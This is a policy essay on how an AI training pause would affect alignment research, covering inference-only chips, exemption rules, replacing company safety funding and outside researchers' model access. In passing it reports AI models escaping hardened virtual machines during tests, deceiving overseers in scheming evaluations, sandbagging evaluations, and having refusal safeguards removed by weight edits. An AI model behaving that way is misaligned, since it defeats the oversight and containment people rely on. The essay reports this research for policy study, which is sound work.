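A rule about hardware could avoid judging individual experiments. In October 2026, Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed one such rule, a ten-year switch to inference-only chips, as a "hardwired pause". He explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. Their makers could also set them up to run only approved models.

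The design of such a chip determines what alignment researchers could do with it. If it keeps the model in ordinary memory, they could load a copy that somebody had retrained elsewhere, unless the chip accepts only approved models. If the manufacturer builds the parameters into the circuits, nobody can change them, but researchers might still be able to add low-rank adapters, which adjust a model's behaviour without altering the original parameters. Taalas, a start-up that unveiled a chip of this sort in February 2026, said the chip could load such adapters. But somebody would first have to train the adapters on a chip that supports training.

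If a model's parameters are fixed in hardware, researchers are more likely to be able to read its internal activity than to retrain it. As *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains, such a chip must still move activations around. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates for each piece of text, and interpretability researchers read them to study the model. A chip could let users copy them out, though a manufacturer interested only in speed has little reason to add that feature. The paper also proposes using materials whose physical behaviour carries out most of the calculation, which would probably make the intermediate steps much harder to record.

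Some ways of studying a model's internals would fail on a chip that blocks training, even if researchers could copy every activation. To find which parts of a model caused an answer, researchers often calculate backwards through it from the answer. Training relies on the same backward calculation, so a chip that prevented it would block this research as well. Researchers could instead switch parts off one at a time and see what changes, which needs only inference but many more runs. They also train small networks to interpret activations, and would need a chip that allows training to do so.

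In Mint, three of the Berkeley researchers propose internationally governed "scientific preserves" where people could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent research. These would be a partial answer. The Astra team, for example, could run its tasks on an inference-only chip and do the retraining at a preserve. Someone would still have to decide what to allow, but only in a few places that inspectors can watch. Limiting the locations matters because any permitted training makes enforcement harder. Barnett points out that monitors must then confirm that only approved jobs are running, and that countries that don't trust the monitoring may demand to see every job or have the chips switched off.

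The old chips would also take time to disappear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that new AI hardware takes years to design and longer to replace existing hardware. Alignment researchers could therefore keep retraining models on ageing chips for part of a ten-year pause. Capabilities researchers could do the same, though the Mint article argues that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

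Slowing the connections between existing chips, which MIRI's draft would also allow, would be cheaper. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. Some start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents and ordinary internet connections. A limit could therefore easily hinder a university cluster without stopping a company determined to get around it.

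### One laboratory above the cap

None of these exemptions would satisfy Belrose, who wants researchers to study models more capable than today's, but a single exempt international laboratory might. In *Taking Control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on training computation and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI under international oversight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Alignment researchers at the consortium could see new failures before anyone else built a similar model, without pressure from commercial rivals to hurry.

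Critics answer that the danger doesn't depend on who builds the model. One critic, commenting on a draft treaty that left the consortium out, argued that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is surely safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If the cap is so high that nobody can be sure, the critic said, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. The critic also thought a ban without exceptions would be easier to defend, because people can accept that nobody may build something, but not that only a favoured group may.

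The dilemma leaves out training runs that could be too risky for several companies in a hurry but acceptable for one careful laboratory that can stop for a year when it sees something strange. Governments already let a few specialised laboratories handle viruses that they wouldn't allow in ordinary ones. But the comparison holds only if the AI laboratory can contain what it makes. OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines during the company's tests this autumn, and the consortium's models would be more capable than those.

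Scher and colleagues don't expect an international body to know how to align advanced AI any better than a company does. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one of several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so it would come at the end of the halt. But their draft treaty leaves room for an earlier start, because Article IV exemptions can permit runs that the general ban would otherwise prohibit, and the list of eligible activities ends with whatever the director-general considers safe. If the United States and China agreed, that clause could allow an exempt laboratory, even though the draft doesn't mention one.

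A laboratory like this would also attract people with other aims. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet a treaty's conditions for relaxing its limits, whatever the purpose of those conditions. They would presumably work as hard to get an exemption. A government that had paid for much of the laboratory might soon ask it for a cure for cancer or a better cyberweapon, and either request would give the staff a reason to build a more capable model than their alignment research needed.

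### Exemptions from the virus research pause

The United States has already tried exempting some projects from a pause on research that can both protect people and endanger them. In October 2014 the government stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

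The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 affected projects. Within months it had exempted seven of them, five on MERS and two on influenza. By the time the pause ended in December 2017, the NIH had identified 21 affected projects and exempted 10. The other 11 had waited for up to three years.

The MERS projects show how a reasonable definition can block the wrong work. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines and drugs had to alter either the mice or the virus. Adapting the virus until it made mice ill counted as making it more harmful to a mammal. Alignment researchers do something similar when they train a model to deceive people so that they can test a way of detecting deception. Exemptions corrected the mistake fairly quickly for MERS, probably because the disease was spreading and urgency was easy to show. Urgency would be harder to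 show for a ten-year programme on aligning future models.

Another project raised the opposite worry. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its experiments combining parts of bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, and the agency agreed on one condition. If a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent, the group had to stop and report it immediately. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of these viruses had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported it right away, which EcoHealth disputed. (The agency also said that the viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.)

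A similar stopping rule could work for alignment research. A team could start without proving that its method has no effect on capability, but would have to stop if the model's score on a broad index rose by more than a set amount. The EcoHealth dispute suggests that someone outside the team should monitor the score. An independent evaluator working at the company could do this, but would have to guard against models trained to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could usually detect such training by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

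The number of applications is a bigger obstacle. The NIH reviewed 21 projects, while one tracker lists 954 AI safety papers for 2026. If even a tenth of those needed an exemption, officials would receive about 95 applications in a year. Many would be for experiments that take only a few weeks, so a three-month review would take longer than the research itself.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

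Each design lets some capabilities research through and wrongly blocks some alignment research.

| Design | Capabilities work it would let through | Alignment work it would wrongly block |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Better training data, and work in secret data centres | New training methods on large models, and some small experiments that also raise capability |
| A safety-compute floor with published results | Gains that a company doesn't mind sharing | Experiments that need secret production methods |
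| A safety-compute floor checked by auditors | Whatever the auditors misjudge | Little, if the auditors are quick and know the field |
| The hardwired pause with scientific preserves | Training on old chips, and better ways of using existing models | Retraining and some study of internals outside the preserves |
| One exempt international laboratory | Whatever the laboratory builds | Work on stronger models by anyone it doesn't admit |
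| Exemptions for urgent projects | Projects that officials decide the rule doesn't cover | Useful work that isn't urgent |

How strict an exemption panel should be depends on how much harm a capabilities project disguised as alignment research would do. Suppose 100 teams apply, of which 80 are doing real alignment research and 20 are mainly pursuing capabilities. A lenient panel approves 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, while a strict panel approves 40 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. The strict panel blocks 36 more alignment projects to stop 7 more disguised ones, which is worth it only if a disguised project does more than about five times as much harm as an alignment project does good.

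Someone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that one breakthrough could undo a treaty would easily accept that ratio. It seems too high for a slowdown of a year or two within one country that still allows companies some capabilities research, because the government would already be tolerating more capability progress than a few disguised projects are likely to add. A published safety floor, with auditors handling the experiments that need production code, suits that kind of slowdown better.

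A decades-long treaty needs tighter rules, but MIRI's draft could allow more alignment research without becoming much looser. It could name alignment research in Article IV, let a team test an unlisted method once under supervision, and set a deadline for inspectors to answer. The hardest case would still be a method like RLHF, which makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Officials could keep such a method alive by letting a few researchers work on it inside a monitored site and forbidding them to publish it, but most of the people who could find its flaws would then never see it.

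## Whether donors and governments could replace company spending

If companies cut their safety teams during a pause, donors and governments would be the obvious alternatives for funding alignment researchers. Donors have pledged far more to charity than the companies' safety teams cost, and some of that money is for AI safety. But researchers have received only a small part of the pledged money, and much of the rest is held in shares of companies that would have to pause.

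### What other funders give

The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and should give about $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. The digest's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another.

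AI safety also includes much more than alignment research, such as policy work and preventing misuse. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the safety research training programme MATS, says that Coefficient's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, nearly 40% of the $400 million. If the same share applied to all the funders in 2026, technical research would get about $700 million. A single grant can change such an estimate a lot. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* mentions a $160 million grant to a research group formed by the merger of Timaeus and Resolution, which is about as much as Coefficient's technical team gave in total in 2025.

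Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is a far smaller funder in this field. It made 27 AI safety grants totaling $10 million in 2025, and the digest forecasts $20 million in 2026.

Public funders give even less. The UK AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time it chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It offers up to £1 million per project, with an average of about £450,000. At its launch it also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. But OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, so a pause could reduce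 it as well.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also supports the Alignment Project. ARIA's own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to find ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within specified limits. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of it.

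### Promises, awards and payments

Little of a large promise may reach alignment researchers in the first year. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started that year with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants by the end of it. The funder digest classifies none of those grants as AI safety.

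In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience (its term for helping society cope with AI), but set no deadline. OpenAI later said the foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, across four programmes. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

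AI resilience is only one of the foundation's four programmes. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising for this programme, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. An equal split across the four areas would give model safety about $33 million. Other money goes to causes further from model safety, such as the $50 million for 163 community nonprofits described in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

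| Funder | Promised or expected | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $1 billion in 2026 | $400 million in 2025 | No separate figure |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $25 billion, no end date | $1 billion in eight months of 2026 | Several hundred million dollars |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | $20 million in 2026 | $10 million in 2025 | No separate figure |
| The Alignment Project | A second round | £27 million | No separate figure |
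| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Anthropic's fund and staff donations, all causes | About $144 billion in shares | Mostly undecided | No timetable for the fund |

The last row is the largest and least certain. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it adds one to three shares for every share an employee pledges to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values all this at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The company's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares. Nobody has said how much of this will go to alignment research. Anthropic's other recent gifts include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits.

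### What there is to replace

Any estimate of total spending on the companies' safety teams is rough. The one below starts from Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies and the earlier figure of about $350 million for Anthropic's safety computing in half a year. The multiples for the other companies are guesses. Even the Anthropic figure is uncertain, because the company doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, as Tom's Hardware notes.

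| Yearly cost at four companies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 373 | 500 | 750 |
| Cost per person | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| **All staff** | **$0.2 billion** | **$0.5 billion** | **$1.1 billion** |
| Anthropic's safety computing | $0.35 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All four companies, as a multiple of Anthropic | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **All computing** | **$0.7 billion** | **$2.1 billion** | **$5.6 billion** |
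| **Total** | **$0.9 billion** | **$2.6 billion** | **$6.7 billion** |

Outside funders could afford to pay the researchers. They expect to give about $1.25 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which exceeds even the high estimate of staff costs. They would also pay less per person than companies do, because nonprofit salaries are lower. At $400,000 each including overheads, 500 researchers would cost $200 million a year. But donors have already promised much of the increase to other projects, so they would have to find new money or break some of those promises.

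Computing power is harder to replace. The middle estimate of $2.1 billion is more than all outside funders expect to give to every kind of AI safety work in 2026, and three times the rough figure for their giving to technical research. Donors might not need to match it, since most published alignment experiments are small and chips could be cheaper to rent if several companies paused at once. A researcher used to OpenAI's clusters would still have to plan her work around a much smaller budget. It might be easier to make companies donate computing power, as the AI Futures Project's safety floor would allow, than to raise billions of dollars to rent it.

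These figures assume that the companies stop paying for safety altogether. If they cut spending by half, the middle estimate of the gap would be $250 million for staff and about $1 billion for computing, which looks manageable for the largest donors if they have cash.

### Donors who own AI shares

Whether donors would have cash depends a lot on share prices. Canelakes puts the charitable commitments at $144 billion with Anthropic's shares at $87.64, but they were worth about $156 billion a few days earlier, when the shares traded at about $95. Each one-dollar fall in the share price reduces their value by about $1.6 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that estimate on the last private price in October, and by the share sale in November the same pledge was worth $112 billion.

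Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 70% of it in AI company shares, and gives away 5% of her wealth each year. If a pause halves the share price, her $7 billion in AI shares falls to $3.5 billion. With her other $3 billion, she has $6.5 billion left, and her yearly giving falls from $500 million to $325 million.

Alignment could lose more than that. If she keeps a promise to give a malaria charity $200 million a year, the money left for everything else, including alignment, falls from $300 million to $125 million, a cut of 58%. Her grants would shrink at the same time as the companies' own safety budgets, and for the same reason. A donor whose money came from supermarkets could make up for a company's cuts more easily than one whose money came from the company.

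She could protect herself by selling early. If she had moved half of her AI shares into other investments before the pause, the same fall in price would leave her with 82.5% of her wealth. But many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait up to a year for most of theirs. Giving shares to a charity removes the risk only if the charity sells them. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That prevents the couple from profiting from the shares, but the nonprofit would still lose money if it held them when the price fell.

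However, the promised fortunes are so large that a fraction of what remained after a crash could be enough. If the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion fell by half, 1% of the remainder would be about $835 million, well above the middle estimate of the cost of all four companies' safety staff. The fall in value might then matter less than whether the foundation could turn its shares into cash and wanted to spend it on alignment.

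It is doubtful that either donors or governments could replace company spending. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so the OpenAI Foundation would have to find private buyers during a pause, when they would be least keen. Investors have already become more cautious, even without a pause. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, still 47% more than in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* makes the same point about wealth that exists mostly on paper.

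Anthropic would also have to be willing to spend its Public Benefit Fund, which is held by a company it wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary private foundation in the United States, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains. If a pause left Anthropic short of money, its managers might well hold on to the shares until the price recovered. That would be a reasonable investment decision, but it would hurt researchers who needed a salary that year.

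### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has suddenly lost a major donor before. In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it might give up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

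The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that they would probably be unable to pay many of the grants they had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. FTX's creditors could also try to recover grants that had already been paid. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million, and Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay about $27 million.

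Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees within about a week, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered fast grants. But Open Philanthropy put most of its other new commitments in this area on hold until late January 2023 while it worked out how much the field could afford, then set a higher standard for new grants. Emergency help therefore took days or weeks and ordinary grantmaking resumed after nearly three months, but nobody replaced the $1 billion a year that the Future Fund had talked about. Coefficient Giving expects to reach that level for AI safety in 2026, four years later.

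Open Philanthropy was less able to help because its donors had become poorer. Much of Moskovitz's wealth was in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost 64% of their value in 2022. That fall and FTX's failure both happened as investors turned against technology and cryptocurrency, though FTX's failure didn't cause the fall. The field's two largest sources of money shrank in the same year even though one fortune came from social media and the other from cryptocurrency. Donors who all own AI shares would be even more likely to lose money at the same time.

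An animal welfare charity's director told KSL that effective altruists, who fund much of AI safety, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The research nonprofit FAR.AI seems to have done this. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. But Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested early in Anthropic. A nonprofit that wants to survive a pause should therefore consider its donors' investments as well as their number.

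Donors could prepare for a pause more easily than they could for FTX's collapse, which came from a fraud that almost nobody expected. They could see a pause law coming months ahead and set aside cash. But they would have a much bigger gap to fill if the companies also cut their own teams.

### Small grants to Soviet scientists

A little money can keep many researchers at work if it arrives soon enough. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, state funding for science collapsed, and pay fell so far that many scientists looked for other work. In 1993, the financier George Soros's International Science Foundation began giving emergency grants of $500 each. More than 28,000 scientists received one, for a total of about $14 million, which is less than a tenth of the grant to Timaeus and Resolution.

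The economist Ina Ganguli measured the effect of the $500 grants in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017). Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in leading journals over the previous few years. Scientists with three papers were probably much like those with two, so the grant is a likely reason for any sharp difference in their later careers. Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science, and that these effects lasted long after the money would have run out.

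Those scientists had few better-paid jobs nearby, and $500 was many months' pay. Alignment researchers have better-paid options, so a grant that covered only their rent wouldn't have the same effect. Paying 500 researchers $250,000 each for a year would cost $125 million. That is nine times as much as the Soviet programme cost, and it would support less than 2% as many people.

The way Soros's foundation chose recipients may be a more useful guide than the amounts it paid. It used a simple publication rule to pay thousands of people without reviewing their research plans. A donor could prepare a similar rule before a pause, such as six months' pay for anyone who had worked on alignment at a frontier company for the past year and then lost the job. Even a funding gap of a month or two pushed some biomedical staff out of research, so quick payments would probably keep more people in alignment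 research than larger ones that arrived a year later.

### California's stem cell agency

Public money can be much larger, but in California it was slow to arrive. Three years after the federal stem cell limits of August 2001, no other public funder had made up for them on a large scale. In November 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which created a state stem cell agency and let it borrow $3 billion to spend over at least ten years. The federal programme, which critics had called inadequate, spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research through the NIH in 2004. Proposition 71 allowed up to about $300 million a year, roughly 12 times as much.

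Then opponents sued, and the state couldn't sell the bonds while the lawsuits continued, so the agency had a budget but almost no cash. It borrowed $45 million from philanthropists, who bought notes that the state would repay only if it won. In July 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger approved a state loan of $150 million.

| Step | Date | Time since the federal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limits | August 2001 | |
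| Vote on Proposition 71 | November 2004 | 3 years 3 months |
| First training grants paid | April 2006 | 4 years 8 months |
| First research grants approved | February 2007 | 5 years 6 months |
| Lawsuits end | May 2007 | 5 years 9 months |
| First bonds sold | October 2007 | 6 years 2 months |

A pause of six months or even two years would end long before money arrived on this schedule. A ten-year pause would leave several years to spend the money, but many of the people it was meant to keep might have found other careers before it arrived. The agency did outlast the federal limits it was created to get around. President Obama lifted them in 2009, and in 2020 Californians voted to let the agency borrow another $5.5 billion.

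### Would a government that ordered a pause also pay?

Supporters of a pause can reply that this is avoidable, because a government worried enough about AI risk to stop the world's most valuable companies from training new models would surely spend a few billion dollars on alignment research. The middle estimate of $2.6 billion a year is about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the research would be a small part of what a pause cost the economy. The government could also include the funding in the law that imposes the pause.

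This is a good reply about affordability, but it is weaker as a prediction. Some legislators would support a pause to protect jobs or to punish technology companies, and they might see alignment research as a way of helping those companies start again. The limits on stem cell research are mixed evidence. The Bush administration funded the research it still allowed, and NIH spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from about $10 million in 2002 to about $40 million in 2005. But American output in the field fell well below what it would otherwise have been.

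Budgets and bills also give little sign so far that governments will pair restrictions on AI with research funding. The American bills described earlier mainly aim to stop or control companies. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes closer to doing both, because it would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before anyone deployed them. That would create public jobs in evaluation but wouldn't fund much work on fixing the problems the tests found. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, to about $3.9 billion. Congress refused and gave it about $8.75 billion, so legislators do protect research budgets, though none of this money was a response to a pause.

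Britain funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, without having ordered a pause. When the project launched, the UK government quoted Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Britain's example makes it more plausible that a government could pay for the field once it was worried enough. But the project's fund is £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and would have to be more than 50 times as large to match the middle estimate of what four companies spend. It would also need enough experienced reviewers to choose among thousands of applications.

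A pause law could avoid the worst delay by providing money from the day it took effect, perhaps through a levy on the companies' sales of existing models. If it didn't, donors could cover the first year or two, as philanthropists did when they bought California's notes. Before the pause began, they would need to hold that money in cash or government bonds rather than AI shares, which would probably lose value when a government stopped companies from training new models.

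## What universities and nonprofits could use while the frontier is frozen

What a well-funded university group could do during a pause would still depend a lot on which models it could study, and how deeply.

### Four levels of access

With the shallowest level of access, researchers can send a model questions and read its answers, which is enough for a lot of alignment research. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave six models a goal and a chance to pursue it by deceiving the people in charge. Five did so in at least one test.

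Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy on them, and the customer can query the copy but can't see its parameters. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on flawed code. They could show that the model then misbehaved outside coding too, but without its parameters they couldn't examine what had changed inside it.

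Finding that out required access to GPT-4o's internals, which only OpenAI had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the model's internal activity before and after similar training and found a pattern linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it.

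The deepest level of access is holding the weights, which lets a researcher change anything in the model without asking. Arditi and colleagues needed this for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They edited one direction out of the weights of 13 open models, which then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. This is a good way to learn how shallow a safeguard is, but a company is unlikely to let outsiders do it to its best model.

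The usual names for these levels are confusing because papers define them differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as asking a model questions and reading its answers, grey-box access as a limited view of its internals, such as the probability it assigns to each token, and white-box access as full access. It counts custom fine-tuning as white-box, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" group with training data and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for access to a deployed model's logs and instructions but none of its internals. A pause law that promised universities "grey-box access" without defining it could give them either token probabilities or server logs, which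 are useful for quite different research.

### What outsiders have now

Most outside researchers who study closed models are at the first level. OpenAI's researcher programme has offered credits of up to $1,000, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. At the price assumed for the Astra experiment, $1,000 buys 50 million tokens, half of what the first 20,000 runs need.

Researchers outside the frontier labs who want to study a model's internals usually have to use an open-weight model, and the biggest ones don't fit on a small group's chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that the US National Science Foundation helps pay for, keeps large open models running on shared chips. A researcher writes a short program naming the activations she wants to read or change, and the service runs it and returns the results.

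The same agency leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which has lent American researchers time on government and company computers since January 2024. It had supported several hundred projects by 2025. AI companies supply some of its resources. OpenAI, for example, pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety and related subjects, so a pause that left OpenAI short of money could also shrink this public program.

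Universities' own computers were very small by company standards in April 2024, when *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and only 10% had any H100s. About 85% had no budget for renting computing power, and 41% had no way to run one job across several machines. Only 50 people responded, mostly PhD students who saw the survey on social media or heard of it from colleagues, so they may not represent universities as a whole.

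With four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, a university or nonprofit could repeat the largest open-model fine-tune by Betley and colleagues in about 20 minutes. Pretraining takes far longer. Khandelwal and colleagues found that even eight H100s would take 32 days to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the 300 billion tokens its developers had used. At that speed, each model in the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, which was the same size but learned from 550 billion tokens, would take about two months.

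Some public machines are now far bigger. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. A group that got 1% of it for a month would have about 39,000 chip-hours, enough for two models like those in the filtering experiment. But hundreds of groups in other subjects also want time on it, and computing time doesn't give researchers access to a closed model's weights.

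### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders have recently gained much closer access to frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access model architecture or customer data.

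Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions, which METR may question in public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. An academic who read the assessment could learn what METR concluded but would struggle to check it.

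OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Part of the work is finding out whether training rewards such behaviour, which is alignment research as well as inspection. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will check the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine its models' internals.

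Assessors can see some of the same resources as OpenAI's staff, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that this is far from the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI limits whom assessors may talk to, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

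These criticisms of the arrangements as oversight are reasonable, but for alignment research the more serious limit is that so few people take part. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI total 12 people, and their main job is to judge risk for the public. A professor with an unusual idea about why models hide their reasoning can't use these arrangements to test it.

Paid evaluators also bring conflicts of interest that academics mostly don't. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter saying embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A publicly funded university group would be easier to trust, if a company gave it access.

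### How a freeze could help

A freeze would stop models from disappearing while people were still studying them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model that about 100 academic papers had used. After researchers complained, it kept Codex available to them. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders need lasting access to the same model to replicate results. A PhD takes four years or more, and a student who begins with today's best model will usually finish after several newer ones have replaced it. If the frontier were frozen, her results would still describe the best model when she published them, and another group could repeat the experiment.

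A company that stops training new models may still change its existing ones, or withdraw them because they cost too much to run. Researchers need the company to keep a fixed copy of each model and tell them when the version on sale changes. A pause alone doesn't guarantee either, but the law imposing it could require both.

Evaluators would also have more time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that longer tests can disrupt release schedules, but there would be no frontier releases to delay during a pause.

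A pause would also make it worthwhile for companies to build deeper access for outside researchers. A company can offer some views of a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Doing this safely takes skilled engineers, who have to decide what each user may see and keep records of who did what, because even token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. Few managers would spend six months building such a system for a model they expect to replace in six months, but it would be a sensible investment for a model that will stay at the frontier for ten years. Engineers who used to train new models could build it.

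Open-weight models could also catch up with the frozen ones. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed models. If only the frontier companies stopped and open developers kept up their pace, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model by the following spring or summer. Researchers could then study its internals and retrain it. Open developers may slow down, though, if part of their speed comes from copying the methods of newer closed models or training on their answers. A model that matched Astra on tests also might not hide its reasoning in the same way.

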